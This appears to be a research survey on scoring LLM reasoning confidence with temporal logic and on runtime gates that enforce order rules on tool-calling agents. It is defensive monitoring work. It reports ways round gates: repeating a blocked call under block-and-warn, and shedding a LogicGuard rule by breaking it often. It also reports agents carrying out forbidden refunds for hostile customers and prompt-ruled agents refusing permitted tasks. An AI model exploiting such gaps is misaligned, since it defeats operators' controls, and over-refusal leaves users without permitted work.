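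A formula needs labels as well as values to show whether a check came before the answer, even if it depends on the order of the values. A label can count as +∞ where it applies and −∞ where it doesn't. For example, G(revise → F[0,2](s ≥ 0.75)) requires confidence to reach 0.75 within two steps of every revision. Mia's trace scores 0.20, because confidence reaches 0.95 two steps after the revision at step 4. A trace with no revision scores +∞, which makes vacuous satisfaction easy to spot.

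The numbers can also be something other than confidence scores. If r is the share of steps so far that are checks, G(answer → r ≥ 0.05) requires at least 5% of the steps so far to be checks whenever the model answers. Mia's trace has one check in six steps, so it passes with a margin of about 0.12.

### A rule with a deadline

Many practical rules allow a problem for a while but set a deadline for fixing it. For example, whenever confidence falls below 0.65, it must reach 0.75 within two steps:

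G(s < 0.65 → F[0,2](s ≥ 0.75))

At each step, the if–then statement holds if confidence is at least 0.65 or if it reaches 0.75 in time. The statement's robustness is the larger of the two margins.

| Step | Confidence | Margin above 0.65 | Best margin above 0.75 within two steps | Larger margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.60 | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
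| 4 | 0.55 | −0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 6 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

"Always" takes the smallest number in the last column, so the trace fails with a robustness of −0.05. The failure comes from step 2, because confidence gets no higher than 0.70 by step 4. Swapping the values at steps 3 and 5 would make confidence recover sooner and raise the robustness to 0.05, so this rule does depend on order.

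The windows at steps 5 and 6 extend past the end of the trace. The table follows Fainekos and Pappas, who cut a window off where the signal ends. If no part of the window remains, "eventually" scores −∞ and "always" scores +∞. Donzé and Maler instead hold the signal at its last value forever. Both conventions give the same scores here because both windows include the last value, 0.95.

The choice does matter for G F[1,2](s ≥ 0.5), which requires every step to have a later step, at most two steps away, with a confidence of at least 0.5. Under the first convention, every finite trace fails because nothing follows the last step. Under the second, Mia's trace passes with 0.20. A dip at the last step breaks the deadline rule under either convention, which is harsh if the run stopped only because it hit its length limit.

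### One step can decide the score

Under the rule "always at least 0.5", a trace with five steps at 0.95 and one at 0.45 scores −0.05, the same as a trace with all six steps at 0.45. Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta (2019), in *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, proposed a score that takes every step into account. If any step violates an "always" rule, their method averages the violations over all the steps, counting steps that pass as zero. With this method, the second trace scores six times as far below zero as the first. If every step passes, the method uses a form of geometric mean. The sign of the score still gives the right verdict, but its size no longer shows how much the step values can change before the verdict changes.

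"Eventually" has the opposite weakness, because one brief spike scores as well as a long stretch at the same height. Donzé and Maler therefore also defined time robustness, which measures how far events can shift in time before the verdict changes. If the deadline rule above allowed three steps instead of two, Mia's trace would pass with an ordinary robustness of 0.05. That score does not account for timing, and the recovery after step 2 would come at the last permitted step. Splitting the check at step 3 into two steps of 0.70 each would make the recovery late, and the trace would fail again.

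### Long and short traces

A longer trace is more likely to break an "always" rule, just as it is more likely to contain a labelling error. If each step has an independent 1% chance of falling below the threshold, about 6% of six-step traces and 75% of 139-step traces break the rule. Longer traces are also more likely to satisfy an "eventually" rule, because the condition only has to hold at one step.

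This can make a rule look more informative than it is. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) cites earlier findings that reasoning models' shorter chains are more often correct. An "always" rule could then appear to pick out correct answers when it mostly picks out short traces. A fair test would compare traces of similar length. Fixed windows don't solve the problem by themselves, because the first six steps are all of Mia's trace but only about 4% of a trace with 139 steps.

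### Thresholds and units

The logic does not determine whether the threshold should be 0.5 or 0.7. Parametric STL leaves such constants open and fits them to data. *Video2STL* (2026) describes this method for robots that learn from demonstrations. In *Temporalizing Confidence*, Mao, Bisliouk and colleagues (2025) tried combinations of thresholds on a held-out set of school mathematics questions. Fitting thresholds this way requires questions with known answers, and the final test has to use different questions.

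A single set of thresholds may not suit even one kind of task. When Mao and colleagues (2026) fitted the same formulas separately to individual questions, the best thresholds for confidence levels and changes in confidence varied considerably, while the best time bounds were more stable. The variation was much larger on BBH, a mixed collection of reasoning tasks, than on CLadder, a set of questions about cause and effect.

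A threshold set for one kind of number can't be reused for another. In *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability*, agreement across samples ranged from 0.14 to 0.75, while scores based on token probabilities were above 0.8 whether or not the answer was correct. No trace could satisfy "eventually above 0.9" using the agreement measure, and every trace would satisfy "always at least 0.5" using the token probability scores. If the signal consists of log probabilities, which are never positive, every trace would violate "always at least 0.5".

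A robustness score is not a probability, even when it lies between 0 and 1. With a threshold of 0.9, "eventually" can't score more than 0.1, however high the model's confidence is. Mao and colleagues (2025) turn robustness into a confidence score by replacing negative values with zero, so narrow and severe failures get the same score. In their 2026 study, they instead pass robustness through an S-shaped curve and fit its position and steepness to data.

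Units also distort the score when a rule combines several signals. Suppose each step must have a confidence of at least 0.5 and be at most 200 tokens long. A step with a confidence of 0.95 and a length of 190 tokens has margins of 0.45 and 10, and its score is the smaller margin, 0.45. The score depends entirely on confidence, even though the length is much closer to its limit in relative terms. Mehdipour and colleagues avoid this by rescaling every signal to lie between −1 and 1 before computing margins.

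## What STL scores of confidence reveal about correct answers

A trace can satisfy a rule about confidence and still end in a wrong answer, so whether high robustness scores go with correct answers has to be tested. Most of the direct evidence comes from two studies by a group at the University of Florida. Both examine confidence in written reasoning, not tool-calling agents. Other researchers cite them, but nobody seems to have replicated either one.

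### Three ways to grade a confidence score

If a model's confidence score is well calibrated, about 70 of every 100 answers given 70% confidence are right. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a score is from being well calibrated, with zero being best. The calculation groups the answers by confidence, finds the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size.

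The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. Always giving a confidence of 0.5 results in a score of 0.25, because every difference is 0.5.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means that every right answer scores higher than every wrong one.

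These measures can disagree badly. Suppose a model gets six out of ten questions right:

| Confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 for every answer | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 for right answers, 0.5 for wrong ones | 0.44 | 0.20 | 1 |

The first score is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which answers to trust, and no rescaling can change that. The second is badly calibrated but picks out every wrong answer, and anyone with some answers already marked right or wrong could fix its calibration by rescaling it.

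### Three hand-written rules

In their 2025 study, Mao and colleagues had the model Qwen-7B solve 432 multiple-choice mathematics questions from the Gaokao, the Chinese college entrance exam. OpenAI's o1 rewrote each question twice, for a total of 1,296, though the three versions of a question aren't independent tests. The rewrites kept the original answers, on the assumption that new wording and notation would not change the problem. That assumption may not always hold, since one of the paper's examples replaces "A ∩ B" with a definition of B alone.

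The confidence values came from token probabilities, from the model's ratings of itself, or from an "internal" measure that the paper explains only briefly. Mao and colleagues suspected that a sudden rise in confidence after a doubtful step is misleading, so they tried four ways of smoothing the signal:

- Causal minimum smoothing caps each value at the lowest earlier value plus a small margin.
- Exponential decay smoothing mixes each value with the average of the earlier ones.
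- Monotonic penalty smoothing acts when confidence rises from below a threshold, and replaces the new value with the average of the old and the new.
- Guarded smoothing stops confidence from jumping from below a threshold to well above it.

The first method penalizes models that correct themselves. In Mia's trace, confidence is 0.55 at the revision, then 0.80 and 0.95. With a margin of 0.05, smoothing lowers the last two values to 0.60, so the signal stays low even after the model has fixed its mistake.

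The researchers then applied one of three STL rules: confidence must eventually exceed a threshold, never drop by more than a set amount, or never change by more than a set amount in either direction. They used the robustness score, with negative values set to zero, as the confidence in the answer, and fitted the thresholds to questions with known answers.

The table gives the calibration errors. Two standard corrections also learn from known answers. Temperature scaling stretches or compresses all scores by one fitted factor, and histogram binning replaces each score with the accuracy observed for scores in the same range.

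| Method | Token probabilities | Self-ratings | Internal measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over steps | 0.141 | 0.542 | 0.603 |
| Best smoothing, no STL | 0.107 | 0.486 | 0.573 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.246 | 0.158 | 0.173 |
| Histogram binning | 0.139 | 0.095 | 0.185 |
| Best STL rule | 0.114 | 0.076 | 0.056 |

The best result, 0.056, came from the rule against drops with exponential decay smoothing. On token probabilities, smoothing without STL did best, and 13 of the 15 combinations of rule and smoothing did worse than a plain average. The "best" rows also make the methods look better than they are, because they show the lowest of several noisy results. One STL combination, for example, had an error of 0.500 with a standard deviation of 0.497 over three runs.

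The fall in error from 0.603 to 0.056 is less impressive than it looks because the plain average was not fitted to known answers. The two standard corrections, which were, also removed most of the error.

The Brier scores are much less encouraging. With STL they all lie between 0.218 and 0.257. The combination with the best calibration error scored 0.253, slightly worse than always answering 0.5. (The paper's text gives its Brier score as 0.056, but the paper's own table has 0.253. The 0.056 is the calibration error.)

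The rule itself may explain this. If confidence hardly changes during a trace, the robustness of "never drops by more than 0.4" is close to 0.4, whether or not the answer is correct. Tuning the permitted drop on known answers then gives every answer a score close to the model's average accuracy, like the first score in the example with ten questions. The study doesn't report an AUROC, which would have shown whether this happened.

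### Learning the formulas from data

For their 2026 study, Mao and colleagues had a program find the formulas, a technique called STL mining. The program receives confidence signals from traces with right and wrong answers and works as follows:

1. It takes 14 simple templates, such as "always above a threshold", and fits the thresholds and time windows of each so that its robustness separates right from wrong answers as well as possible.
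2. It computes each fitted template's robustness at every step and treats the result as a new signal, positive where the template holds and negative where it fails.
3. It builds larger formulas from these signals by joining templates with "and" or "or", or by putting one inside "always" or "eventually".
4. It keeps two sets of formulas, one typical of right answers and the other of wrong ones.

Joining the templates in pairs gives 182 formulas, not counting different choices of threshold. With so many candidates, some will fit the training traces by chance, so the researchers measured performance on held-out traces.

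No single set of thresholds suited every question, so a neural network reads the question and the confidence signal and sets the thresholds, the time windows and the curve that converts robustness into confidence. The structure of the formula stays fixed, so a reader can still see that it requires high confidence at the end, but not why "high" means 0.7 for one question and 0.9 for another.

Because the network takes the question as input, it could learn which kinds of question the model gets wrong without using the shape of the signal. This probably doesn't explain most of the performance, since a version with fixed thresholds had an AUROC within 0.03 of the full method in every test.

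### Good calibration, weaker ranking

The tests covered all twelve combinations of three models (Qwen3-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3-8B) and four benchmarks (Gaokao mathematics, SciQ science questions, CLadder and BBH). The competing methods included the average token probability, the model's evaluation of its own answer, and self-consistency, which measures how often several sampled answers agree.

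Another competitor, InternalInspector, uses the network's internal activity. It had a lower calibration error than STL for Qwen3 on the Gaokao questions (0.064 against 0.109), but some of its reported results are impossible. For Gemma 3 on BBH, its calibration error of 0.995 would mean that its confidence was almost entirely wrong, but its Brier score of 0.001 would mean that it was almost perfect. A Brier score can't be lower than the square of the calibration error, and four of the twelve pairs of scores break this limit. The comparisons below exclude this method.

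Against the rest, STL had the lowest calibration error in nine of the twelve combinations but the highest AUROC in only four. A selection:

| Model and benchmark | STL: ECE | Best rival: ECE | STL: AUROC | Best rival: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, SciQ | 0.005 | 0.010 (self-evaluation) | 0.521 | 0.789 (self-consistency) |
| Qwen3, Gaokao | 0.109 | 0.091 (self-consistency) | 0.777 | 0.800 (average probability) |
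| Qwen3, BBH | 0.052 | 0.197 (self-evaluation) | 0.650 | 0.595 (self-consistency) |
| Gemma 3, CLadder | 0.018 | 0.096 (self-consistency) | 0.667 | 0.644 (average probability) |
| Llama 3, CLadder | 0.009 | 0.179 (self-consistency) | 0.519 | 0.553 (self-consistency) |

The last row is close to the "0.6 for every answer" case. Its scores have excellent calibration but barely distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A teacher could use such scores to estimate how many of a hundred answers are right, but they would be little help in choosing which ones to check.

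The calibration comparison also gives STL an advantage, because the STL method was trained on marked answers from the same benchmark and the three rivals in the table weren't. The 2025 study addressed this by including temperature scaling and histogram binning, but the later study didn't. AUROC is a fairer measure because it depends only on how scores rank the answers, and stretching or shifting a rival's scores doesn't change that ranking.

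Some of the SciQ results are also inconsistent with each other. For Gemma 3, self-consistency has a Brier score of 0.049 and STL has one of 0.245, although both have calibration errors of about 0.05 and AUROCs of about 0.58. With such weak ranking, a Brier score of 0.049 is possible only if nearly all the answers were right, and 0.245 only if closer to half were. It is therefore very unlikely that the two methods were tested on the same answers. Llama's SciQ results have the same problem.

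A separate test, on a benchmark the paper doesn't name, varied the number of formulas. The AUROC was 0.610 with two formulas, 0.617 with ten and 0.614 with sixteen, which means that a right answer scored higher than a wrong one about 61% of the time. One formula for right answers and one for wrong answers did almost as well as eight of each.

### Patterns that carry over to other tasks

Mao and colleagues also compared the formulas mined on different benchmarks, measuring the overlap between two sets as the number of formulas they share divided by the number that appear in either. Depending on the model, the average overlap was 0.74 to 0.81 for wrong answers and 0.47 to 0.55 for right answers. They conclude that failures look alike across tasks, while successes vary by task.

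To test this, they mined formulas on BBH and used them on the other three benchmarks. Dropping the right-answer formulas and keeping only the wrong-answer ones lowered the calibration error in eight of nine cases. For Qwen3 on SciQ, it fell from 0.506 to 0.176. But the AUROC changed by less than 0.03 in every case and fell in four. The right-answer formulas had therefore put the confidence scores on the wrong scale for the new task but had little effect on their ranking. A few graded answers from the new task might have corrected the scale.

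The two sets are also more alike than they sound. The paper lists four representative formulas for each, and three of the wrong-answer formulas have the same form as the negation of a right-answer formula. For example, "eventually low" is the opposite of "always high".

### Did the order do the work?

Neither study tested whether the order of the confidence values mattered. Three of the eight representative formulas, "always high", "eventually low" and "Recovery", ignore order. Despite its name, "Recovery" requires only at least one low value and at least one high value, in either order, so a trace that falls from high to low confidence also satisfies it.

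The average token probability also ignores order, so it is a useful baseline. STL had a higher AUROC in 11 of the 12 combinations, but typically by only about 0.02. The exceptions are Qwen3 and Gemma 3 on BBH, where the gain was 0.11. The larger gain could be an effect of order or of trace length, because BBH mixes many kinds of task.

To help settle this, one could randomly shuffle the confidence values within each trace, recompute the changes between steps, and repeat the whole procedure. If the AUROC stayed the same, order contributed nothing. Trace length and the confidence values themselves couldn't explain a difference, because shuffling changes neither. The formulas would need to be mined again, because thresholds fitted to the real traces might not suit the shuffled ones, which could lower the AUROC even if order didn't matter.

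A second version should leave the last step in place, because that step usually states the answer. If the AUROC fell only when the last step moved, the useful information would be the model's confidence in its answer rather than the order of the reasoning before it.

*Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) applied this kind of control to a network's internal activity by shuffling the sentences within each trace and refitting its model. The refitted model predicted the activity worse than a simpler baseline in every setting. So the activity has an order, although the test didn't concern right and wrong answers.

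Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly*, came closer to what the STL studies need. They gave every token an instability score that combines the model's uncertainty about the next token with how much its probabilities have just shifted, and took the highest score among the first 50 tokens. On 300 school mathematics problems, this maximum predicted wrong answers from the small model Llama-3.2-1B with an AUROC of 0.664. Shuffling the scores within each trace lowered the AUROC to 0.617, so about 70% of the advantage over guessing remained. The difference of 0.047 is itself uncertain, because the model solved only about 37 of the 300 problems and the 95% confidence interval for the original AUROC runs from 0.545 to 0.769.

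The same study has some evidence that the timing of instability matters. In 100 traces from this model, 46% of the answers were right when instability peaked in the first quarter of the trace, compared with 14% when it peaked in the second half. However, the second figure comes from only 14 traces, two of which had right answers.

In a much larger sample, a measure that ignores order did better. *REWIND* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 9,951 solutions to competition problems by Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The average uncertainty per token predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.746, compared with 0.724 for the largest rise in uncertainty from one token to the next. Order can still help with finer tasks, such as finding the individual tokens where a model makes something up. In *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026), a detector that read the tokens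 as a sequence beat one that judged them separately by 11 AUROC points, and the study attributes 44% of that gap to order.

On this evidence, order probably adds something to confidence scores, but less than the overall level of confidence does.

### Other ways to use confidence over time

Token probabilities may be a poor signal for rules about sudden changes. *ParaTempo* (2026) found that token-level uncertainty fluctuates mostly because of local wording, while the answer the model is heading towards stays the same. An unusual word can therefore cause a response to violate a rule against sharp drops in confidence.

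*Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* avoids this by requiring that entropy, a measure of how much the model's five sampled answers disagree, not rise noticeably from one step to the next. In STL, the rule is G(d ≤ 0.01), where d is the change in entropy. On 300 school mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B got 68.8% right when its trace satisfied the rule and 46.8% when it didn't. On 500 harder problems, the figures were 63.7% and 30.4%.

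This rule's robustness depends only on the size of the largest rise. Among traces that broke the rule, that size had almost no correlation with correctness (−0.02). The true-or-false verdict was informative, but the margin, STL's main attraction, added almost nothing for these traces. The number of rises was a better predictor of correctness.

This study didn't shuffle its traces either. A trace whose five samples agree at every step obeys the rule in any order, and such traces probably come from easy questions. Length is a concern here too, because preferring shorter traces did as well as the rule (0.310 against 0.311) when the study ranked the 300 traces from most to least trustworthy and averaged the error rate over all possible cut-offs.

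Two members of the Florida group, Mao and Venkat (2026), also tried a method without STL. Their *Recurrent Confidence Chain* keeps a running confidence that combines each new step with the history so far. On Gaokao mathematics, its calibration errors for Qwen3 and Gemma 3 were 0.036 and 0.051, well below the 0.109 and 0.131 of mined STL formulas. On CLadder, STL did better, with errors of 0.035 and 0.018 against 0.051 and 0.110. Even the plain average got different results in the two studies, so the set-ups differed and the comparison is only rough. Mao and Venkat don't report AUROC.

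Instead of choosing a formula, one can train a small network on the whole confidence sequence. Liu, Liu and Ran (2026) did this in *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning*, using up to 2,048 token values from the end of each trace. Their network ranked traces better than an average of the same values did, and values near the end were the most informative. *STEP* (2026) likewise found that later steps were more informative. These results support STL templates such as "high at the end", but they are equally consistent with the idea that confidence in the answer itself is what matters.

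Better ranking improved the final answers only slightly. Liu and colleagues sampled 128 traces for each question and weighted each trace's vote by its score. This raised accuracy over a simple majority vote from 93.3% to 94.1% on school mathematics, from 94.7% to 94.9% on competition mathematics and from 81.7% to 82.4% on science and mathematics exams. Each set had 300 test questions, so the largest gain is about two questions.

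## Enforcing an order and training for it

A monitor becomes a gate when it tests a step before the step takes effect. When an agent proposes a tool call, the gate adds the call to the trace and runs the monitor. The software executes the call only if the longer trace doesn't permanently break a rule. For example, the re-check rule for Mia's trace requires a new check after a revision. The monitor is "pending" after step 5, and an answer at step 6 would move it to "broken". A gate blocks the answer, returns the monitor to "pending" and waits for another step.

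The software then has to respond to the refusal. It can return an error, explain which rule the call would have broken, sample a new step from the model or substitute a step from elsewhere. It can also end the run or bring in a person. This choice strongly affects whether the agent finishes its task.

### What blocking can and cannot enforce

Blocking works for rules of the form "never this before that". A refund without an approval breaks such a rule at one identifiable call, so blocking that call prevents the violation. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) point out in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* that once a tool has run, hiding its result from the agent doesn't undo what the tool did.

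Blocking calls can't make a required event happen. If every refund must eventually lead to a confirmation, there is no single call to refuse, so Elkoussy and Perez leave "eventually" rules out of their gate and score them after the run. Anand and colleagues get further in MENTOR by treating the end of the run as a step. Their agents finish by calling "done", and the gate blocks that call while a required event is missing. This turns "a booking eventually happens" into "no stopping before a booking", which a gate can enforce. But the agent could still make harmless, useless calls until it runs out of time.

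A gate can also leave an agent with no permitted way to finish. The support agent from earlier must eventually hand every case to a person, but never after closing it. Closing a case before handing it over breaks neither rule at that moment, but the gate must then block both the handover and the end of the run. A good gate would block the closing, because it checks before each call whether the agent could still finish afterwards without breaking a rule.

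MENTOR analyzes the rules in advance by turning them into a game on a graph, in which the agent chooses a call and the environment chooses the result. Each position records what the rest of the trace must satisfy. MENTOR marks the calls that break a rule immediately or make a later violation unavoidable. It also marks the calls that make progress, because an agent that receives only refusals can keep proposing blocked calls. For instance, when MENTOR blocks a flight booking, it names the distance check that has to come first. If it has access to the model's token probabilities, it can also rule out the tokens of forbidden calls and make those of useful calls more likely. In tests covering eight domains, small open-weight models with MENTOR complied with the rules more often than proprietary models without it.

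### Agent-C

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a system that gates tool calls as the model writes them. Its rule language has five main predicates, in which P and Q are tools and φ₁ and φ₂ are conditions on the calls.

| Predicate | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Before(P, φ₁, Q, φ₂) | Every call to P that meets φ₁ has an earlier call to Q that meets φ₂ |
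| After(P, φ₁, Q, φ₂) | Every call to P that meets φ₁ has a later call to Q that meets φ₂ |
| Seq(P, φ₁, Q, φ₂) | At least once, a call to P that meets φ₁ comes before a call to Q that meets φ₂ |
| Forall(P, φ₁) | Every call to P meets φ₁ |
| Exists(P, φ₁) | At least one call to P meets φ₁ |

One rule for a shop's assistant uses Before to require that the assistant call the tool that finds a customer by email before it looks up an order. That search must have succeeded, and the customer it found must own the order. The trace may not show who owns the order, so Agent-C reads this from the shop's database.

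Agent-C translates each rule into first-order logic, with variables for the positions of the steps. Before becomes

∀t ((call(t) = P ∧ φ₁) → ∃t′ (t′ < t ∧ call(t′) = Q ∧ φ₂))

and After is the same with t′ > t. To test a proposed call, Agent-C combines these formulas with a description of the trace so far, including the call, and leaves the later steps open. It then asks Z3, a program that determines whether logical formulas can all be true together, whether some finite completion satisfies everything. Agent-C allows the call only if the answer is yes. This catches dead ends like the early closing. However, the solver may fill in the open steps however it likes, so a "yes" can depend on a future login that fails in practice.

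With an open-weight model, Agent-C can control the choice of tokens. The model writes the tool's name and then its arguments, and the software checks the type of each argument during writing. If the finished call fails the test, Agent-C deletes it back to the name and lets the model try again, with a penalty against writing the same thing. Companies that sell access to closed models don't expose all the token probabilities this requires, so with those models Agent-C has to discard the output and prompt again. On airline tasks with the small model Qwen3-8B, deleting and resuming used 40% fewer input tokens and 54% fewer output tokens than prompting again. After a set number of failed attempts, the software records an error that the model can read at its next step.

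Kamath and colleagues prove that any call Agent-C allows will keep a compliant trace compliant. A trace counts as compliant if some completion would still satisfy the rules, but the agent may not produce that completion. If an agent stops while an After rule still requires a call, Agent-C can only mark the run as having ended in error.

The researchers ran three trials of Agent-C on τ-bench, which simulates customer service, using 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the customer. Conformance is the share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule, and utility is the share it completed without breaking one. With Agent-C, every model had 100% conformance in both settings.

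| Model | Retail conformance without Agent-C | Retail utility, without → with | Airline conformance without Agent-C | Airline utility, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 23.5% | 11.3% → 42.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% → 39.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 37.7% | 25.5% → 53.3% | 35.3% | 17.3% → 35.8% |
| GPT-5 | 91.9% | 71.0% → 73.6% | 71.3% | 38.0% → 42.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.0% | 76.5% → 80.5% | 70.0% | 42.0% → 43.5% |

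Perfect conformance is expected, since the gate blocks any call the rules forbid. Utility is more informative, but it favours the gate because it counts only tasks completed without breaking a rule. Without Agent-C, Qwen3-32B broke a rule in 62.3% of the retail tasks, so it couldn't have scored above 37.7% however many it completed. The two stronger models gained between 1.5 and 4.8 percentage points in utility, so the gate didn't reduce their compliant completions.

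The case for a gate is stronger when the customer is hostile. In 17 further retail tasks, the customer tried to get something the policy forbids, such as a refund to a different account. Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful action in 29% of them without Agent-C and in none with it. Newer models may resist such customers better on their own. The extra checking raised Qwen3-32B's average time for an ordinary task from 333 to 480 seconds.

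### Warning the agent or ending the run

Elkoussy and Perez (July 2026) compared two ways of responding to a violation. Their agents followed twelve types of procedure using arithmetic tools with meaningless names. In one procedure, the agent fetches a list of numbers, passes the even ones to one tool and the odd ones to another, and adds up the results. The rules came from a correct trace for each problem. The compliance score is the weighted share of rules that a run satisfies, with about 73% of the weight on the order and number of calls.

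Under "block-and-warn", the gate refuses a violating call and sends a warning, but lets the call through if the agent immediately repeats it exactly. Under "soft-block", repeating the call does not override the refusal, and the run ends after repeated violations of the same rule. Each model did 360 runs in each setting.

| Model | Compliance: no gate | Block-and-warn | Soft-block | Accuracy: no gate | Block-and-warn | Soft-block |
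|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 | 32.5% | 30.0% | 27.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 | 50.8% | 91.1% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 | 43.3% | 40.3% | 41.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 | 55.6% | 78.6% | 32.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 | 98.9% | 84.2% | 91.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 | 94.4% | 71.1% | 64.4% |
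| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 | 82.8% | 76.7% | 59.7% |

Block-and-warn improved compliance for five of the seven models. Average accuracy also rose, from 65.5% to 67.4%, but only because Gemma-4-31B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash improved so much. The other five models gave fewer correct answers with the warnings than without them.

Enforcing an order can make a model less accurate. Without a gate, DeepSeek-V4-Pro satisfied only 15% of the rules about the overall sequence but got 94% of the answers right, so it evidently had another method that worked. The warnings raised its compliance with those rules to 66% but lowered its accuracy to 71%. That loss of accuracy isn't justified for harmless arithmetic, but it could be for a clinical agent, where skipping a check can hurt a patient.

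Ending the run lowered accuracy for all seven models and compliance for three. An agent can't recover from a mistake or finish its task after the software has stopped it. Stopping an agent can also cause harm, for example if it has withdrawn money from one account but not yet deposited it in another. Elkoussy and Perez acknowledge this problem but couldn't observe it in their arithmetic tasks.

Block-and-warn is unsuitable for dangerous calls because an agent can override any block by repeating the call. In these tests, agents did so after only about 1% of warnings about sequence and 4% of warnings about arguments.

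Xiao and colleagues achieved a much better trade-off with ContrAgent, which writes rules as contracts. Each contract has an assumption about the environment, such as "the policy service supplies valid refund limits", and a guarantee about the agent, such as "refunds stay within those limits". If something goes wrong, the verdict shows whether the assumption or the guarantee failed. ContrAgent can block a call, redirect it to a safe alternative or pass it to a person, and it tells the model what to do first. If an "eventually" requirement is still open at the end of a session, ContrAgent sends the agent a reminder and records a failure if the agent still does nothing.

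They tested it with Gemini 2.5 Flash on SOPBench, which covers seven kinds of customer service, using 40 tasks for each. The benchmark's procedures permit some of the tasks and forbid others.

| Set-up | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks correctly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Agent without the rules | 91% | 32% |
| Rules in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| Second language model judging each call | 24% | 98% |
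| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

An agent with the rules in its prompt refused many tasks it should have done. It completed only 18% of permitted tasks with ten or more constraints, while ContrAgent stayed at 77% or above. Differences between the rules probably explain much of the contrast with the arithmetic tests. SOPBench's rules state what must be true before an action but let the agent choose how to get there. Elkoussy and Perez derived their rules from one correct trace, so those rules prescribe almost the whole sequence.

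### Intervening before a violation

The gates described so far wait for the agent to propose a forbidden call. Alamdari and colleagues extended their monitor TRAC to estimate whether a violation is coming. At each step, the software samples several ways in which the next three steps might go, runs the monitor on each, and takes the share that break a rule as the risk. If two of ten samples break it, the risk is 0.2. When the risk exceeds a threshold, the software intervenes in one of three ways:

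- Resampling generates five versions of the next step and keeps the one with the fewest predicted violations.
- Prompting adds the part of the rule that still has to be satisfied, in plain English, and tells the model to double-check. (This is the formula left over from progression.)
- Substitution takes the step from a second copy of the model, whose prompt contains the rules but not the task.

In their formula for the risk, the sampled steps after the first receive no new input, so the forecast can't account for what the tools or the user will reply.

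Alamdari and colleagues ran each method 40 times in the same three environments as their auditing tests. Violations became less frequent overall, with no significant loss in task performance, and every combination of model and environment improved with at least one intervention. That last result is fairly weak evidence, because the best of three noisy comparisons will often look like an improvement. Sampling also can't guarantee compliance, because all the samples may miss a violation and the replacement step may break the rule too. An ordinary gate behind the predictor would stop the forbidden calls that the predictor misses.

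In these systems, the rules exist before the run. Gokhale, Srivastava and Bullo (2025), in *LogicGuard*, have a second language model write new ones by reviewing finished runs. In the game Minecraft, for example, it can add a rule against making a wooden pickaxe when the agent already has one:

G(has_wooden_pickaxe → X ¬craft_wooden_pickaxe)

In LogicGuard, a verifier checks each action the agent proposes and makes the agent choose again if the action breaks a rule. On 100 simulated household tasks, LogicGuard raised completion by 25% over an existing planner.

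Many of these rules prevent waste, so LogicGuard can do without them. It drops a rule that the agent has tried to break too often, and if the rules together forbid every action, it falls back on a minimal set written by people. This is a sensible way to keep the agent from getting stuck on efficiency rules, but it would be a bad way to treat a safety rule, because an agent could get rid of the rule by trying to break it often enough.

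### Training a model to follow the order

Training can change which steps a model proposes in the first place. Elkoussy and Perez used their compliance score to fine-tune Qwen3-4B, a model with about four billion parameters. The model made 16 attempts at each problem, and training made the better attempts more likely. The reward for an attempt was

R = 0.5 C + 0.25 A + 0.25 e⁻ᵈ

where C is the compliance score. A is 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format and 0 otherwise. The distance d measures how far the attempt is from the correct sequence of calls. A missing call, an extra call or a wrong tool adds 1, and the right tool with wrong arguments adds 0.5. An attempt with one extra call and one wrong argument has d = 1.5, so e⁻ᵈ is 0.22 instead of the maximum of 1. An attempt that satisfies only some of the rules still earns part of the reward, which gives the model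 something to learn from before it can complete a whole procedure.

The training set had 300 problems, based on 15 simplified procedures of three to eight calls.

| Test | Accuracy, before → after | Compliance, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Full benchmark | 13.4% → 57.2% | 0.562 → 0.775 |
| Two procedures left out of training | 7.7% → 46.2% | 0.628 → 0.803 |
| Trained procedures with new tool names | 23.1% → 61.5% | 0.647 → 0.772 |

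The last two rows suggest that the model learned more than particular sequences and names, though each row is based on only 39 problems. On the full benchmark, the average number of calls fell from 50.5 to 9.1. The original model had been cycling through the tools without making progress.

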